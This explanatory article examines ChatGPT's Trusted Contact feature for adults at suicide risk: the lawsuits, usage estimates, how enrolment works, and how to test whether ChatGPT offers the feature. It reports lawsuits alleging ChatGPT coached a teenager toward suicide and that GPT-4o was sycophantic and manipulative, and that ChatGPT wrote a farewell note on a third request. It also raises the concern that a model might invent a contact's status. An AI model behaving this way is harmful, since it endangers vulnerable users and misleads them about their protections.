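# NPR's September 2026 search for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature

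## What Trusted Contact is and why NPR went looking for it

Trusted Contact is an optional setting in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. It lets an adult name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user's conversations suggest a serious risk of suicide. OpenAI launched it in May 2026. In September reporters at NPR, the American public radio network, set out to learn whether they could find the setting and get it working, and they judged it hard to find. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone who is, can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. In the United Kingdom, Samaritans run a similar service.)

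*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 May, describes an opt-in feature. The user names a friend, relative or caregiver as a contact, who must accept an invitation before the feature works. If OpenAI's software later detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, a small team of trained people reviews the case and decides whether to alert the contact. The short alert gives the general reason for concern and suggests checking in, but leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis lines and professional care, reasoning that social connection is among the strongest protections against suicide. The head of the American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on the feature, endorsed that reasoning in the launch post.

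### The safeguards that came first

Before May 2026, adults who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide got help only from the software itself. OpenAI described the measures then in place in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). Since early 2023, it had trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to answer in supportive language. Separate programs called classifiers checked the replies and blocked those that broke the rules. ChatGPT also showed people who expressed suicidal intent a helpline message, which directed them to a local crisis line such as 988. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

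The company acknowledged that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that over a long conversation "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that it should have withheld. This weakness is serious because the people who rely on a chatbot most have the longest conversations with it.

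Two months later OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading rated the updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI put reliability above 95% in long conversations, which it had picked because they were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who compared replies also preferred the new model to the older GPT-4o, though across the whole exercise they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was good. The results are encouraging, but they cover only the quality of ChatGPT's replies, and even a perfect reply reaches only the user.

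OpenAI's August post also addressed that gap, saying the company was considering letting people opt in to having ChatGPT reach a chosen contact for them "in severe cases". A week later, OpenAI previewed 120 days of work that included trusted contacts. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said it would make "a focused effort" to launch as many of the changes as possible that year.

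Trusted Contact builds on an earlier alert system for parents of teenagers. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their accounts with their children's (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). If the software detects signs that a teenager on a linked account may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but thought that was better than staying silent. In July 2026 it extended the alerts to other situations, including bans on teenagers' accounts for violent activity, according to an update to the Swedish edition of the announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025).

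Adults got Trusted Contact the following May. It resembles the parental alert in most respects, but the defaults differ. Once a parent and a teenager have linked accounts, parental alerts go out unless the parent has opted out, and a worried parent can start the process by sending the invitation. An adult's worried friend can't start it, because only the user can name a contact. Being easy to find therefore matters much more for Trusted Contact, since nobody else can turn it on for a person at risk who never comes across the setting.

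### The lawsuits

OpenAI published its August 2025 post on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company, although Character.AI, another chatbot firm, had faced a similar one the year before. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son towards suicide and systematically isolated him from his family when he talked about his troubles.

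In a court filing of 25 November 2025, OpenAI said a full reading of the chats showed that the boy's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors dating back several years before he first used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported these claims. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The number of referrals, if accurate, supports the company's account of what ChatGPT told him, but it doesn't show whether anyone close to him knew he was at risk.

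On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) and psychologically manipulative. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve cases, not all of them about a death. OpenAI had supported the move, which the Raines opposed.

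The litigation has kept growing since Trusted Contact appeared. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers thirteen complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful, for example by assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. The families' cases were still before the court in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

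The timing is consistent with Trusted Contact being a response to all this, but OpenAI did not mention the suits when it launched the feature, and the idea of an opt-in contact was on its list by the day the Raines sued. OpenAI did write in August 2025 that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to describe its safety plans sooner than it had intended.

### How many users talk about suicide

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's post of October 2025. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, a number that Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* repeated when Trusted Contact came out. The sum is short:

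0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

That makes about 1.2 million people a week. Each person is counted once, even if they write about suicide every day that week. The count includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may leave out people who only hint. OpenAI also gave a figure for messages, 0.05%, but it measures something different because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

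The detection also makes mistakes. OpenAI said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people will flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy. These numbers are only an illustration, and OpenAI did not give error rates alongside its 0.15%. But they show that a small change in method could greatly change the count of something this rare.

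The estimate also depends on the total number of users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the old share to the new total and got over 1.35 million people a week, cautioning that this holds only if the user count is accurate. The arithmetic is correct, but the extra 150,000 people come entirely from the growth in users, and the calculation assumes that newer users talk about suicide as often as those who were there in October 2025. OpenAI had warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

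Both totals include teenagers, who cannot use Trusted Contact, so neither is the number of people it could serve. Adding up the weeks would not give a yearly figure either, because it would count many people more than once. Still, even if the true number were half the estimate, it would be 600,000 people in a week. With that many people, it would matter if an optional feature reached even a small fraction of them, and it would also matter if most of them never saw it.

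### NPR's reports on Sophie Rottenberg

NPR came to the subject through Sophie Rottenberg's family. Its health correspondent, Rhitu Chatterjee, told Sophie's story on air in July 2026 (Chatterjee, 2026, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*), and a longer written report followed in August.

Rottenberg had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. In the autumn of 2024 she was sleeping badly and anxious about finding a job, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, who helped her find a therapist. By Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. Her parents, her therapist and her best friend had not known that she was suicidal. Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used a prompt popular on Reddit to set it up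 as a therapist named Harry.

NPR cited a survey in which three in ten American adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they would be a burden to others, and that a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental.

The older safeguards worked up to a point in Rottenberg's case. When she wrote of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave the number 988. It is unclear whether she called. The chatbot twice refused to write a farewell note for her, but wrote one the third time. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, read the log for NPR. She thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but missed the state she was in, and should have explored why she would not tell her therapist.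 Whiteside, who struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult, said people in that position feel so alone that they do not realise how many others have been through the same thing and found someone they could trust.

Chatterjee reported that Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, and that she and her husband chose not to sue. But Reiley does believe that without the chatbot more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over to the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". Nobody can test that, and we cannot learn from a single case how often a chatbot takes the place of a friend or a parent. Still, the case closely matches the situation that OpenAI says it built Trusted Contact for.

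Both pieces then describe the new feature, mostly in OpenAI's words. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that it had seen "good adoption", but the company didn't say how many people had opted in or how often it sent alerts, so it is hard to know what the phrase means. When the programme's host asked whether the feature was helping people at risk, Chatterjee answered, "We don't know yet."

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University's school of public health, called Trusted Contact "kind of a small step in the right direction". She pointed out that a user can get round it by opening another account, and that a contact who does not accept the invitation may add to the strain on someone already struggling. She complained more broadly that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user. She would prefer OpenAI to work with services like 988,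 so that a trained counsellor could join the conversation when someone begins to talk about suicide.

Opening a second account is easy, which would weaken almost any safeguard tied to an account. The point about responsibility seems more serious, because it depends on how much work the user has to do, which anyone with a ChatGPT account can look into. NPR's reporters tried to switch the feature on in September. Neither the July broadcast nor the August report describes an attempt to do so.

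## What NPR's reporters tried and what they found

NPR's reporters looked for Trusted Contact about four months after its launch and judged it hard to find. What follows draws on sources other than NPR's September report, so it doesn't establish who searched, which accounts and devices they used, whether ChatGPT ever brought the feature up, whether anyone finished the setup, or what OpenAI replied. It also doesn't include NPR's reasons for its verdict, which matter because "hard to find" could mean several things.

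Users might never learn that Trusted Contact exists, fail to reach the setting, or get stuck because their contact hasn't accepted the invitation. Each problem would need its own fix, such as publicity for people who have never heard of the feature or a clearer menu for those who can't reach the setting.

### What OpenAI had told users

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced on 7 May that Trusted Contact would arrive "over the coming weeks". The notes don't mention the feature again through 30 October, though they cover many other changes, including minor ones such as a Snake game that some users can play while an image loads. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in June, it wrote that users would get a notice inside the product once the change reached them. OpenAI didn't promise such a notice in the Trusted Contact entry, but it may still have shown people one, since release notes don't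 record everything that appears on screen.

OpenAI does introduce some features on screen. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools. Teenagers who get it first see five pop-ups, including one about wellbeing, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* places the feature directly in the settings menu under its own name, which should make it easy to reach. One version of the page also says users can ask ChatGPT to check their trusted contact status or explain how to manage a contact, but another version leaves this out. If ChatGPT answers such questions correctly, a user who knows what the feature is called shouldn't be stuck for long. Judging by the help page, the likelier weakness is that people don't know about the feature, but someone has to try it to find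 out whether it works as described.

### How much a small search can show

Reporters looking for a feature have advantages over most of the people it is meant for. They know it exists, have time to search, and are presumably not in crisis. They can also ask a colleague to stand by and accept the invitation. If they still fail, that is fairly strong evidence of a problem, but success would be only weak evidence that a distressed person could manage. However, heavy users may know ChatGPT's menus better than a reporter does. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, knew the product well enough to set it up as a therapist.

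A search for the feature can also fail for ordinary reasons. Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, so a reporter signed in to an employer's ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace would not have it. OpenAI offers the feature in most countries but not all. The gradual rollout is a less likely explanation by September, although the release notes never announced that it was complete. On 21 September OpenAI also announced a Privacy Center that was rolling out under Help on the web and under Settings on phones, so two people might have seen different menus that month.

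Then there is the number of accounts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three reporters each try one account and ChatGPT mentions the feature to none of them. If ChatGPT told half of all users about it, three misses in a row would still happen one time in eight:

(1 − 0.5)³ = 0.125

If none of twelve accounts sees a mention of the feature, it is very implausible that half of all users see one (the chance of that result would be about 1 in 4,000). If 20% of users saw one, the same result would still occur about 7% of the time. These calculations also assume that the accounts are drawn independently from all users, but accounts from a single newsroom are not, since they probably share a country and perhaps a type of subscription. A handful of attempts can therefore establish that some users see no mention, but not what share of users that is.

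A larger test of ChatGPT's separate parental alerts suggests that the age of an account may also matter. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gave ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. These conversations lasted up to an hour, according to Geoffrey Fowler's account of the institute's work, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). The testers received four alerts on other accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute took this to mean that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

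*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings because much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. OpenAI also said that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity first. The institute, which learned of this delay only after its tests, stood by its conclusion and replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. More than three hours could still fall within "several", so the delay might explain the missing alerts. OpenAI's objection about testing before the launch looks weaker, because the institute had meant to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch and confirmed that its accounts had the new teen features before it repeated the prompts.

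Parental alerts and offers to enrol a trusted contact may well work differently. But if ChatGPT also considered an account's history when deciding whether to suggest a trusted contact, reporters using new accounts could miss a suggestion that long-standing users receive. Repeating the search on an account used for months would be an easy way to check.

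## Finding the setting and completing enrolment

Someone who already knows about Trusted Contact can set it up without waiting for ChatGPT to suggest it. The user's part is a short form in the settings menu. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* gives these steps:

1. Open Settings and choose Trusted contact.
2. Select Add contact.
3. Enter the person's name and email address. A phone number is optional, though OpenAI recommends adding one.
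4. Tick the consent box.
5. Select Save changes.

ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation, and they have one week to accept it. The feature stays inactive until they do.

### Reaching the form

According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, published around the time of the launch, users on a computer click their name in the bottom-left corner, choose Settings and look for the feature in the menu. On a phone, they tap their name, scroll to App Settings and choose the feature there.

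Someone who doesn't know the feature's name could easily look in the wrong place. ChatGPT's settings include a Safety page, where adults can turn on a filter for violent, sexual and similar material, and a Security page, which covers hackers and unfamiliar devices. OpenAI's directions show Trusted contact as a separate item alongside these pages. A user who tries Safety first may find only the filter and conclude that ChatGPT has no other safety features. *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help article about the filter, doesn't mention Trusted Contact. The Safety page may still link to the feature, and the menus may have looked different when NPR's reporters searched them in September.

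### When the setting is missing

The user and the contact must both be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and each account can have only one contact. The feature is available only on personal accounts, not on ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's help pages don't mention any message telling ineligible users why they can't see the setting.

It's easy to look in the wrong account. A student whose university provides ChatGPT Edu won't find the setting in that account. They could name a contact in a personal account, but that wouldn't cover what they write in the university's workspace. Since 30 October, OpenAI has been rolling out a way to stay signed in to two personal accounts on a phone, but each has its own settings, so someone who confides in ChatGPT on both would need to enrol twice. People can also chat on OpenAI's website without signing in and, in much of Europe, use ChatGPT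 through WhatsApp without an account, but those chats wouldn't have a contact attached.

An adult may also be unable to find the setting because ChatGPT has misjudged their age. It estimates whether each user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the estimate can change and can move an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave a date of birth when signing up. The article doesn't mention Trusted Contact, but an account in the teen version presumably loses access to it because the feature is only for adults.

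OpenAI warns these users by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT that asks them to verify their age. To verify, they send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company called Persona. They can see how ChatGPT classifies them under Settings, then Account, then Age. Not every account can use verification, and in November a fault in the phone apps was showing the "Verify age" option to some people who couldn't use it. OpenAI says users can verify at any time if a new estimate has moved them out of the adult version. But having to find an identity document before they can name a friend is a lot to ask of a person in distress.

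### What the contact has to do

The invitation can arrive by email, text message, WhatsApp or a message inside ChatGPT, depending on which details the user gave and whether the contact has an account, which isn't required. According to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the contact opens the invitation, reads an explanation of the role and selects Accept. The invitation includes the user's name and contact details so the contact can get in touch with them.

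Enrolment fails if the contact declines, doesn't respond within the week or is ineligible, for example because they are too young. In each case OpenAI tells the user and suggests choosing someone else. OpenAI deliberately keeps this notice general. According to its *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the user learns only that the person is "unable to be their trusted contact at this time". This spares the contact some awkwardness, but the user can't tell whether a friend refused or missed an email. The vagueness may also worsen the strain that Holly Wilcox warned of, because someone already struggling might assume the worst.

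If a contact declines, the same user can never invite them again. OpenAI applies no such rule when an invitation expires, so a second attempt should be possible then. The ban presumably protects people from repeated requests by someone they want to avoid, but it also applies to a friend who presses Decline by mistake or because they want more time to think. A friend who wants more time would do better to let the invitation expire.

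If the user mistyped the contact's email address and gave no phone number, the contact would not receive the invitation, and the user might not find out until it expired a week later. A stranger could also receive the user's name and email address. Adding a phone number gives the invitation a second way to reach the contact, and telling the contact to expect it would reveal the mistake sooner.

OpenAI recommends talking to the person before sending the invitation, though ChatGPT doesn't require this. For example, it suggests explaining that it can be hard to ask for help directly and asking whether the person would feel comfortable checking in. It also advises users to say what kind of check-in they would like, such as a phone call.

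Users may find it harder to tell that enrolment has succeeded than that it has failed. Pictures in OpenAI's launch post show three screens: an introduction, the form, and a confirmation that ChatGPT has sent the invitation. A user who stops at the confirmation could easily believe the feature is working. OpenAI's help pages mention a notice for when the contact can't take part, but none for when the contact accepts. Users can check by going back to the setting or asking the contact.

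### How long enrolment takes

Suppose a user fills in the form at 9 a.m. on Monday 14 September 2026, and the contact accepts at 9 a.m. on Thursday the 17th. OpenAI could not send an alert during those three days, whatever the user wrote to ChatGPT, but could send one after the contact accepted.

If the contact never replied, the invitation would expire on Monday the 21st. The user might then name someone else the same day, and if that person also took three days to accept, the feature would start working on Thursday the 24th:

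7 days + 3 days = 10 days

A quick refusal would have been better for this user than silence, because they could have moved on to the second person sooner.

A three-day delay hardly matters for someone who enrols while they are well, since it is less than 1% of a year. But that percentage is a fair measure of the risk only if every day is equally dangerous. People may be most likely to look for a feature like this when they are getting worse, and for them the first few days could matter most.

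A user might instead open the same form at 11 p.m. on that Monday because they are thinking about suicide. They have to choose a person, find an email address and send the invitation, and the person may be asleep. If the person accepts at 8 a.m., no alert will have been possible for nine hours. Even a person who accepted within minutes might not be alerted to what the user had written earlier that evening. OpenAI says the monitoring can lead to an alert "once they accept", which suggests that earlier messages don't count, although it doesn't address this case directly.

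The invitation itself might help a little, because a friend who received one late at night might wonder why and call. But it is meant to explain the role of trusted contact, and a busy person could reasonably leave it until the weekend. Someone in danger that night should call the friend directly, or call or text a crisis line such as 988, since neither depends on anyone accepting an invitation. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone for safety and says it isn't an emergency service.

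OpenAI's suggested wording has users tell a friend that they are having a hard time and need support. Someone who can say this has already asked for help, and the people who most need an alert may be those who can't bring themselves to say it. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, did not tell her therapist about the suicidal thoughts she described to ChatGPT. A user could skip the conversation and send only the invitation, but would still have to let one person know that they might need checking on.

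### Changing or removing a contact

OpenAI's launch post said users could "remove or edit" their contact in settings, but users can't change individual details directly. To correct a phone number, the user must remove the contact, confirm the removal, enter all the details again and save them. ChatGPT then sends a new invitation, and the contact again has one week to accept.

ChatGPT also notifies contacts when a user removes them. A sister whose number has changed could get a message that she is no longer a trusted contact, followed by a request to become one. If nobody has warned her, she may be confused or even hurt, and she might ignore the request, or decline it and be permanently ruled out.

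Any change leaves a gap because a user can have only one contact and can't keep the old one until a replacement accepts. If our Monday user changed the contact's number in November and she took another three days to respond, OpenAI would have nobody to alert during that time. A user who isn't at immediate risk can shorten the gap by arranging to make the change when both people are at their phones. Someone going through a bad period might do better to leave an old phone number in place if the email address still works.

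Contacts who have already accepted can also leave, but they must write to OpenAI's support team, and removal can take up to a week. During that week, they could presumably still receive an alert. OpenAI sends the user the same general notice as for a declined invitation, and the user then has to find someone else.

### How people could learn of the setting

Most ways to hear about Trusted Contact work best for people who are already looking for it. OpenAI announced the feature on its website and in its release notes, and the press covered the launch. Searching for "contact" in OpenAI's help centre brings up the right articles, but also pages about unrecognised charges and reaching the sales team. Few people would think to search for that word unless they had some idea that the feature existed.

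When a user turns 18 and their account moves from the teen version of ChatGPT to the adult one, any link to a parent's account ends, and the parent stops receiving parental alerts. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* mentions that adults can add a trusted contact for extra support. That is a good place to mention it, because the young person has just lost a similar protection and nothing replaces it automatically. They can link the accounts again, but the article does not indicate that this would restore the alerts.

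OpenAI notifies teenagers about a week before it automatically moves them to adult accounts, and may afterwards show a notice that they have more features and settings. Some also receive an email with a "Review settings" button. The button opens the Safety page, but OpenAI's directions for Trusted Contact lead elsewhere in the menu. An 18-year-old could follow the email, look over the content filter and never see the form for naming a contact. The automatic move was still rolling out in September, so not everyone who turned 18 would have received these messages.

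People may also learn about the feature when someone names them as a trusted contact. The invitation explains the feature, and they may decide to enrol too. Invitations could eventually reach many people who never read technology news, but that depends on how many users enrol.

In June, OpenAI's overview of the feature only directed users to the settings menu. By August, OpenAI had added advice to ask ChatGPT about a contact's status, though how much this helps depends on the information ChatGPT has.

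### What ChatGPT can know about its own features

The language model that writes ChatGPT's replies was trained on text gathered up to a certain date. It has no access to the user's screen and can't inspect the app, so it may lack information about the product that people tend to assume it has. If a feature is newer than the training text, information about it has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI can put it in hidden instructions that the model receives with each conversation, or the model can search the web. The model can also look something up in the user's account if OpenAI has built a connection to it.

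OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, two days before it announced Trusted Contact. Unless OpenAI had included unpublished material, the model's training could not have covered the launch. It might have covered OpenAI's plans from the previous autumn, in which case the model might have told a user that such a feature was under consideration. OpenAI has since updated that model and introduced newer ones, which may have more information about the feature. But the menus also keep changing, and a model trained on an old layout can confidently give wrong directions.

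A web search would solve much of this, since the public help pages give the menu path. But ChatGPT doesn't search before every answer, and it can't browse the live web for users who have turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting. Even when it does search, it may find an old article or a description of the wrong app.

To check whether a particular user has an active contact, ChatGPT would need access to the account's record, because no public page contains the answer. OpenAI's advice to ask about "status" implies that ChatGPT has such access, at least on some accounts, but the help page doesn't explain how that access works. If the connection failed, ChatGPT might return a message that it couldn't check, or produce a plausible answer anyway.

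If ChatGPT wrongly tells a user that their contact has accepted, the user may count on an alert that OpenAI can't send, and may have no reason to doubt it. That would be much worse than a wrong menu path, which the user would notice after losing a few minutes. It is safer to confirm ChatGPT's answer in Settings.

A tester could easily check how well ChatGPT handles these questions by asking for the menu path on several accounts, with and without web search, and comparing the answers with what appears on screen. They could then ask for the contact's status before sending an invitation, while it is pending, and after the contact accepts. The pending stage would be the most revealing, because a model that guesses could easily report a sent invitation as an active contact.

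Such a test should also include people who have never heard the feature's name. Someone who has read the help page can easily ask ChatGPT to "check your trusted contact status," but others might ask whether ChatGPT can let a friend know if they are ever in trouble. A useful answer would have to connect that question to the setting.

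## Whether ChatGPT offers the feature to someone who mentions suicide

People in distress are more likely to write to ChatGPT about how they feel than to ask about its settings. Those who have never heard of Trusted Contact may learn of it only if ChatGPT mentions it. OpenAI has not promised that ChatGPT will do so, either in the launch post or in the later help pages and release notes.

ChatGPT can respond to a mention of suicide in several ways, some of which are easy to confuse. It may show a helpline message or urge the user to talk to someone they trust. If the user has already enrolled in Trusted Contact, it may warn them that OpenAI might alert their contact. An enrolment offer would instead suggest that the user set up the feature. A reporter who sees ChatGPT ask "is there someone you trust?" could mistake the question for an enrolment offer, although it doesn't lead to the setting.

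### What OpenAI has promised

The helpline message has a title such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users "may see" it when the company's systems detect signs of mental or emotional distress, so it isn't only for people who mention suicide. ThroughLine, an outside partner, helps OpenAI match the crisis lines to the user's location. OpenAI doesn't pass the conversation to the crisis line, and nothing further happens unless the user contacts the line.

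In its launch post, OpenAI uses firmer language for some cases. It writes that ChatGPT "will surface localized crisis resources" when someone asks for instructions for self-harm. It also says ChatGPT "will still encourage" people to contact hotlines or emergency services, but adds "when appropriate", which gives the company a lot of discretion.

The wording about friends and family is weaker. In the launch post, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "may encourage" people to contact several kinds of help, including "trusted people in their lives". OpenAI used similar wording in October 2025, again with the qualifier "when appropriate". Encouragement can work faster than Trusted Contact, since a user who calls a friend straight away doesn't need OpenAI to alert anyone, but the friend hears nothing if the user doesn't call.

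In August 2025 OpenAI was also exploring one-click messages or calls to saved contacts, with suggested wording to make it easier to start the conversation. It didn't mention one-click messages when it launched Trusted Contact, but the warning that enrolled users see does include suggested wording.

OpenAI's clearest commitment is to give that warning. If the software flags an enrolled user's conversation for human review, OpenAI says, "ChatGPT will let you know that we may notify your trusted contact." It says "may" because the reviewers haven't yet decided whether to send an alert. OpenAI adds that if the user gets no warning, the conversation won't go to reviewers and the contact won't receive an alert. OpenAI made the same promise in the June version of the page.

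OpenAI consistently describes enrolment in Trusted Contact as something the user starts, and doesn't mention ChatGPT offering it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the feature "will allow adult users to designate someone". At launch, it wrote that users "can add one adult" from their settings, and its release notes said "you may choose" a contact there. Its setup instructions don't describe a prompt from ChatGPT either.

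The advice to ask ChatGPT about managing a trusted contact comes a little closer, but it only helps people who already know the feature exists. OpenAI also promises that it "will let you know" if an invitation fails, but this only covers people who have already tried to enrol.

The entries for 10 to 13 November in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's newer release notes, don't mention the feature either. They cover other changes, including a shopping wallet and the retirement of older voice modes.

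None of this proves that ChatGPT never offers the feature. OpenAI could be testing an offer on some accounts without announcing it, or the model could find the feature in a web search and mention it. An offer also looks technically feasible, because ChatGPT already shows a notice when it detects distress, and since August some paying users have seen home page suggestions based on their past conversations. If ChatGPT can check a user's trusted contact status, as OpenAI's help page implies, it could make the offer only to people who haven't enrolled.

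ChatGPT would need to check that an account has the setting before offering it to someone who has just written about suicide. It is also unclear whether a crisis is a good time to ask anyone to fill in a form.

### Who has a contact to alert

The table shows what OpenAI's documents imply for each kind of user. "Detects" refers to the monitoring that can lead to an alert, and an enrolled user is one whose contact has accepted.

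| | The monitoring detects a serious risk | The monitoring misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Enrolled user** | ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may alert their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers decide whether to send the alert. | The user gets no warning and the contact gets no alert. |
| **Unenrolled user** | OpenAI has no contact to alert. It hasn't promised an enrolment offer. | OpenAI has no contact to alert. It hasn't promised an enrolment offer. |

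In any of these cases, ChatGPT may still show a helpline message or urge the user to talk to someone. The helpline message appears for a wider range of distress than the monitoring covers, and the model may detect something the monitoring misses. So seeing "Help is available" doesn't mean that OpenAI is about to tell anyone.

Better detection may improve ChatGPT's replies to a user who hasn't enrolled in Trusted Contact, but it can't produce an alert. If the feature had existed when Sophie Rottenberg was confiding in ChatGPT and she hadn't set it up, OpenAI would have had no contact to notify, even if the software had recognised every mention of suicide.

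The share of people at risk whose contact receives an alert can therefore never be higher than the share who have enrolled. As an invented example, say that 2% of the adults at serious risk have enrolled, and that detection and review together lead to an alert for 60% of them:

0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012

That is 1.2% of the people at risk. Perfect detection and review would raise the figure to 2%. If enrolment rose to 10% while detection and review stayed the same, it would be 6%. OpenAI hasn't published either number, and people who enrol may differ from those who don't in how openly they write. But if enrolment is anywhere near 2%, getting more people to enrol would raise the figure far more than improving the software.

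Someone waiting for a contact to accept also belongs in the bottom row, because OpenAI can't alert the contact until they accept. Offering enrolment during a crisis would therefore mostly help in a later crisis.

### How to test it

Anyone with enough accounts could test whether ChatGPT invites users to enrol. The accounts should be personal ones belonging to adults who haven't enrolled. Testers should first check that Trusted contact appears in Settings, because if it doesn't, the lack of an invitation might only mean that the account isn't eligible.

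Half the accounts should be new and half should have months of ordinary use, in case offers to enrol depend on an account's history, as parental alerts seemed to in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

Clinicians should help write the messages, which could come in five grades:

- an ordinary conversation, for example about cooking
- a bad week, with no mention of suicide
- a wish not to be alive
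- thoughts of suicide without a plan
- a stated intention to act

None of these messages needs to mention a suicide method. Several clinicians should grade each message separately, because OpenAI's own clinicians often disagreed when they judged ChatGPT's replies. The cooking conversation is a control. If ChatGPT suggests Trusted Contact just as often there, then OpenAI is advertising the feature to everyone, whether or not they mention suicide.

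Some scripts should be a single message and others run for an hour or more, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Testers should write the follow-up messages in advance so that they don't steer ChatGPT towards the answer they expect.

Unless the user turns memory off, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, so the nine earlier runs on an account may influence the tenth. Temporary chats avoid this because by default they neither use nor create memories. But they also prevent ChatGPT from using the history that the older accounts are supposed to supply, and they might not show every notice that a normal chat does. Using each account for a single conversation avoids these problems but requires many more accounts. It also allows for the possibility that ChatGPT makes the offer once and never repeats it.

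Testers should also record the date, subscription and model. In October OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6, using the Luna version for the Free and Go plans and the Sol version for Plus and Pro, so a result from September, including NPR's, might not hold for the newer models. OpenAI also said in September that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes, so the model that answers a message about suicide may not be the one the user picked.

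Testers should count an enrolment offer only if it names Trusted Contact or links to the setting. They shouldn't count a suggestion like "You could reach out to a friend" or an offer to help write that friend a message. They should separately count helpline messages and encouragement to contact someone. Two people should score each conversation without knowing how old the account is. They will need screen recordings as well as the text, because an offer might appear as a notice outside the model's reply. It could also arrive later, by email or at the next sign-in, so it makes sense to keep checking each account for a week.

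Using only unenrolled accounts also avoids sending a frightening message to someone's friend or relative. Testing the warning would require a few enrolled accounts, with colleagues who know about the test as their contacts. Those tests could take up the time of the people who review real cases, so testers should run as few as possible. Nobody who is struggling with suicidal thoughts should have to spend all day typing these scripts.

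### How many conversations it would take

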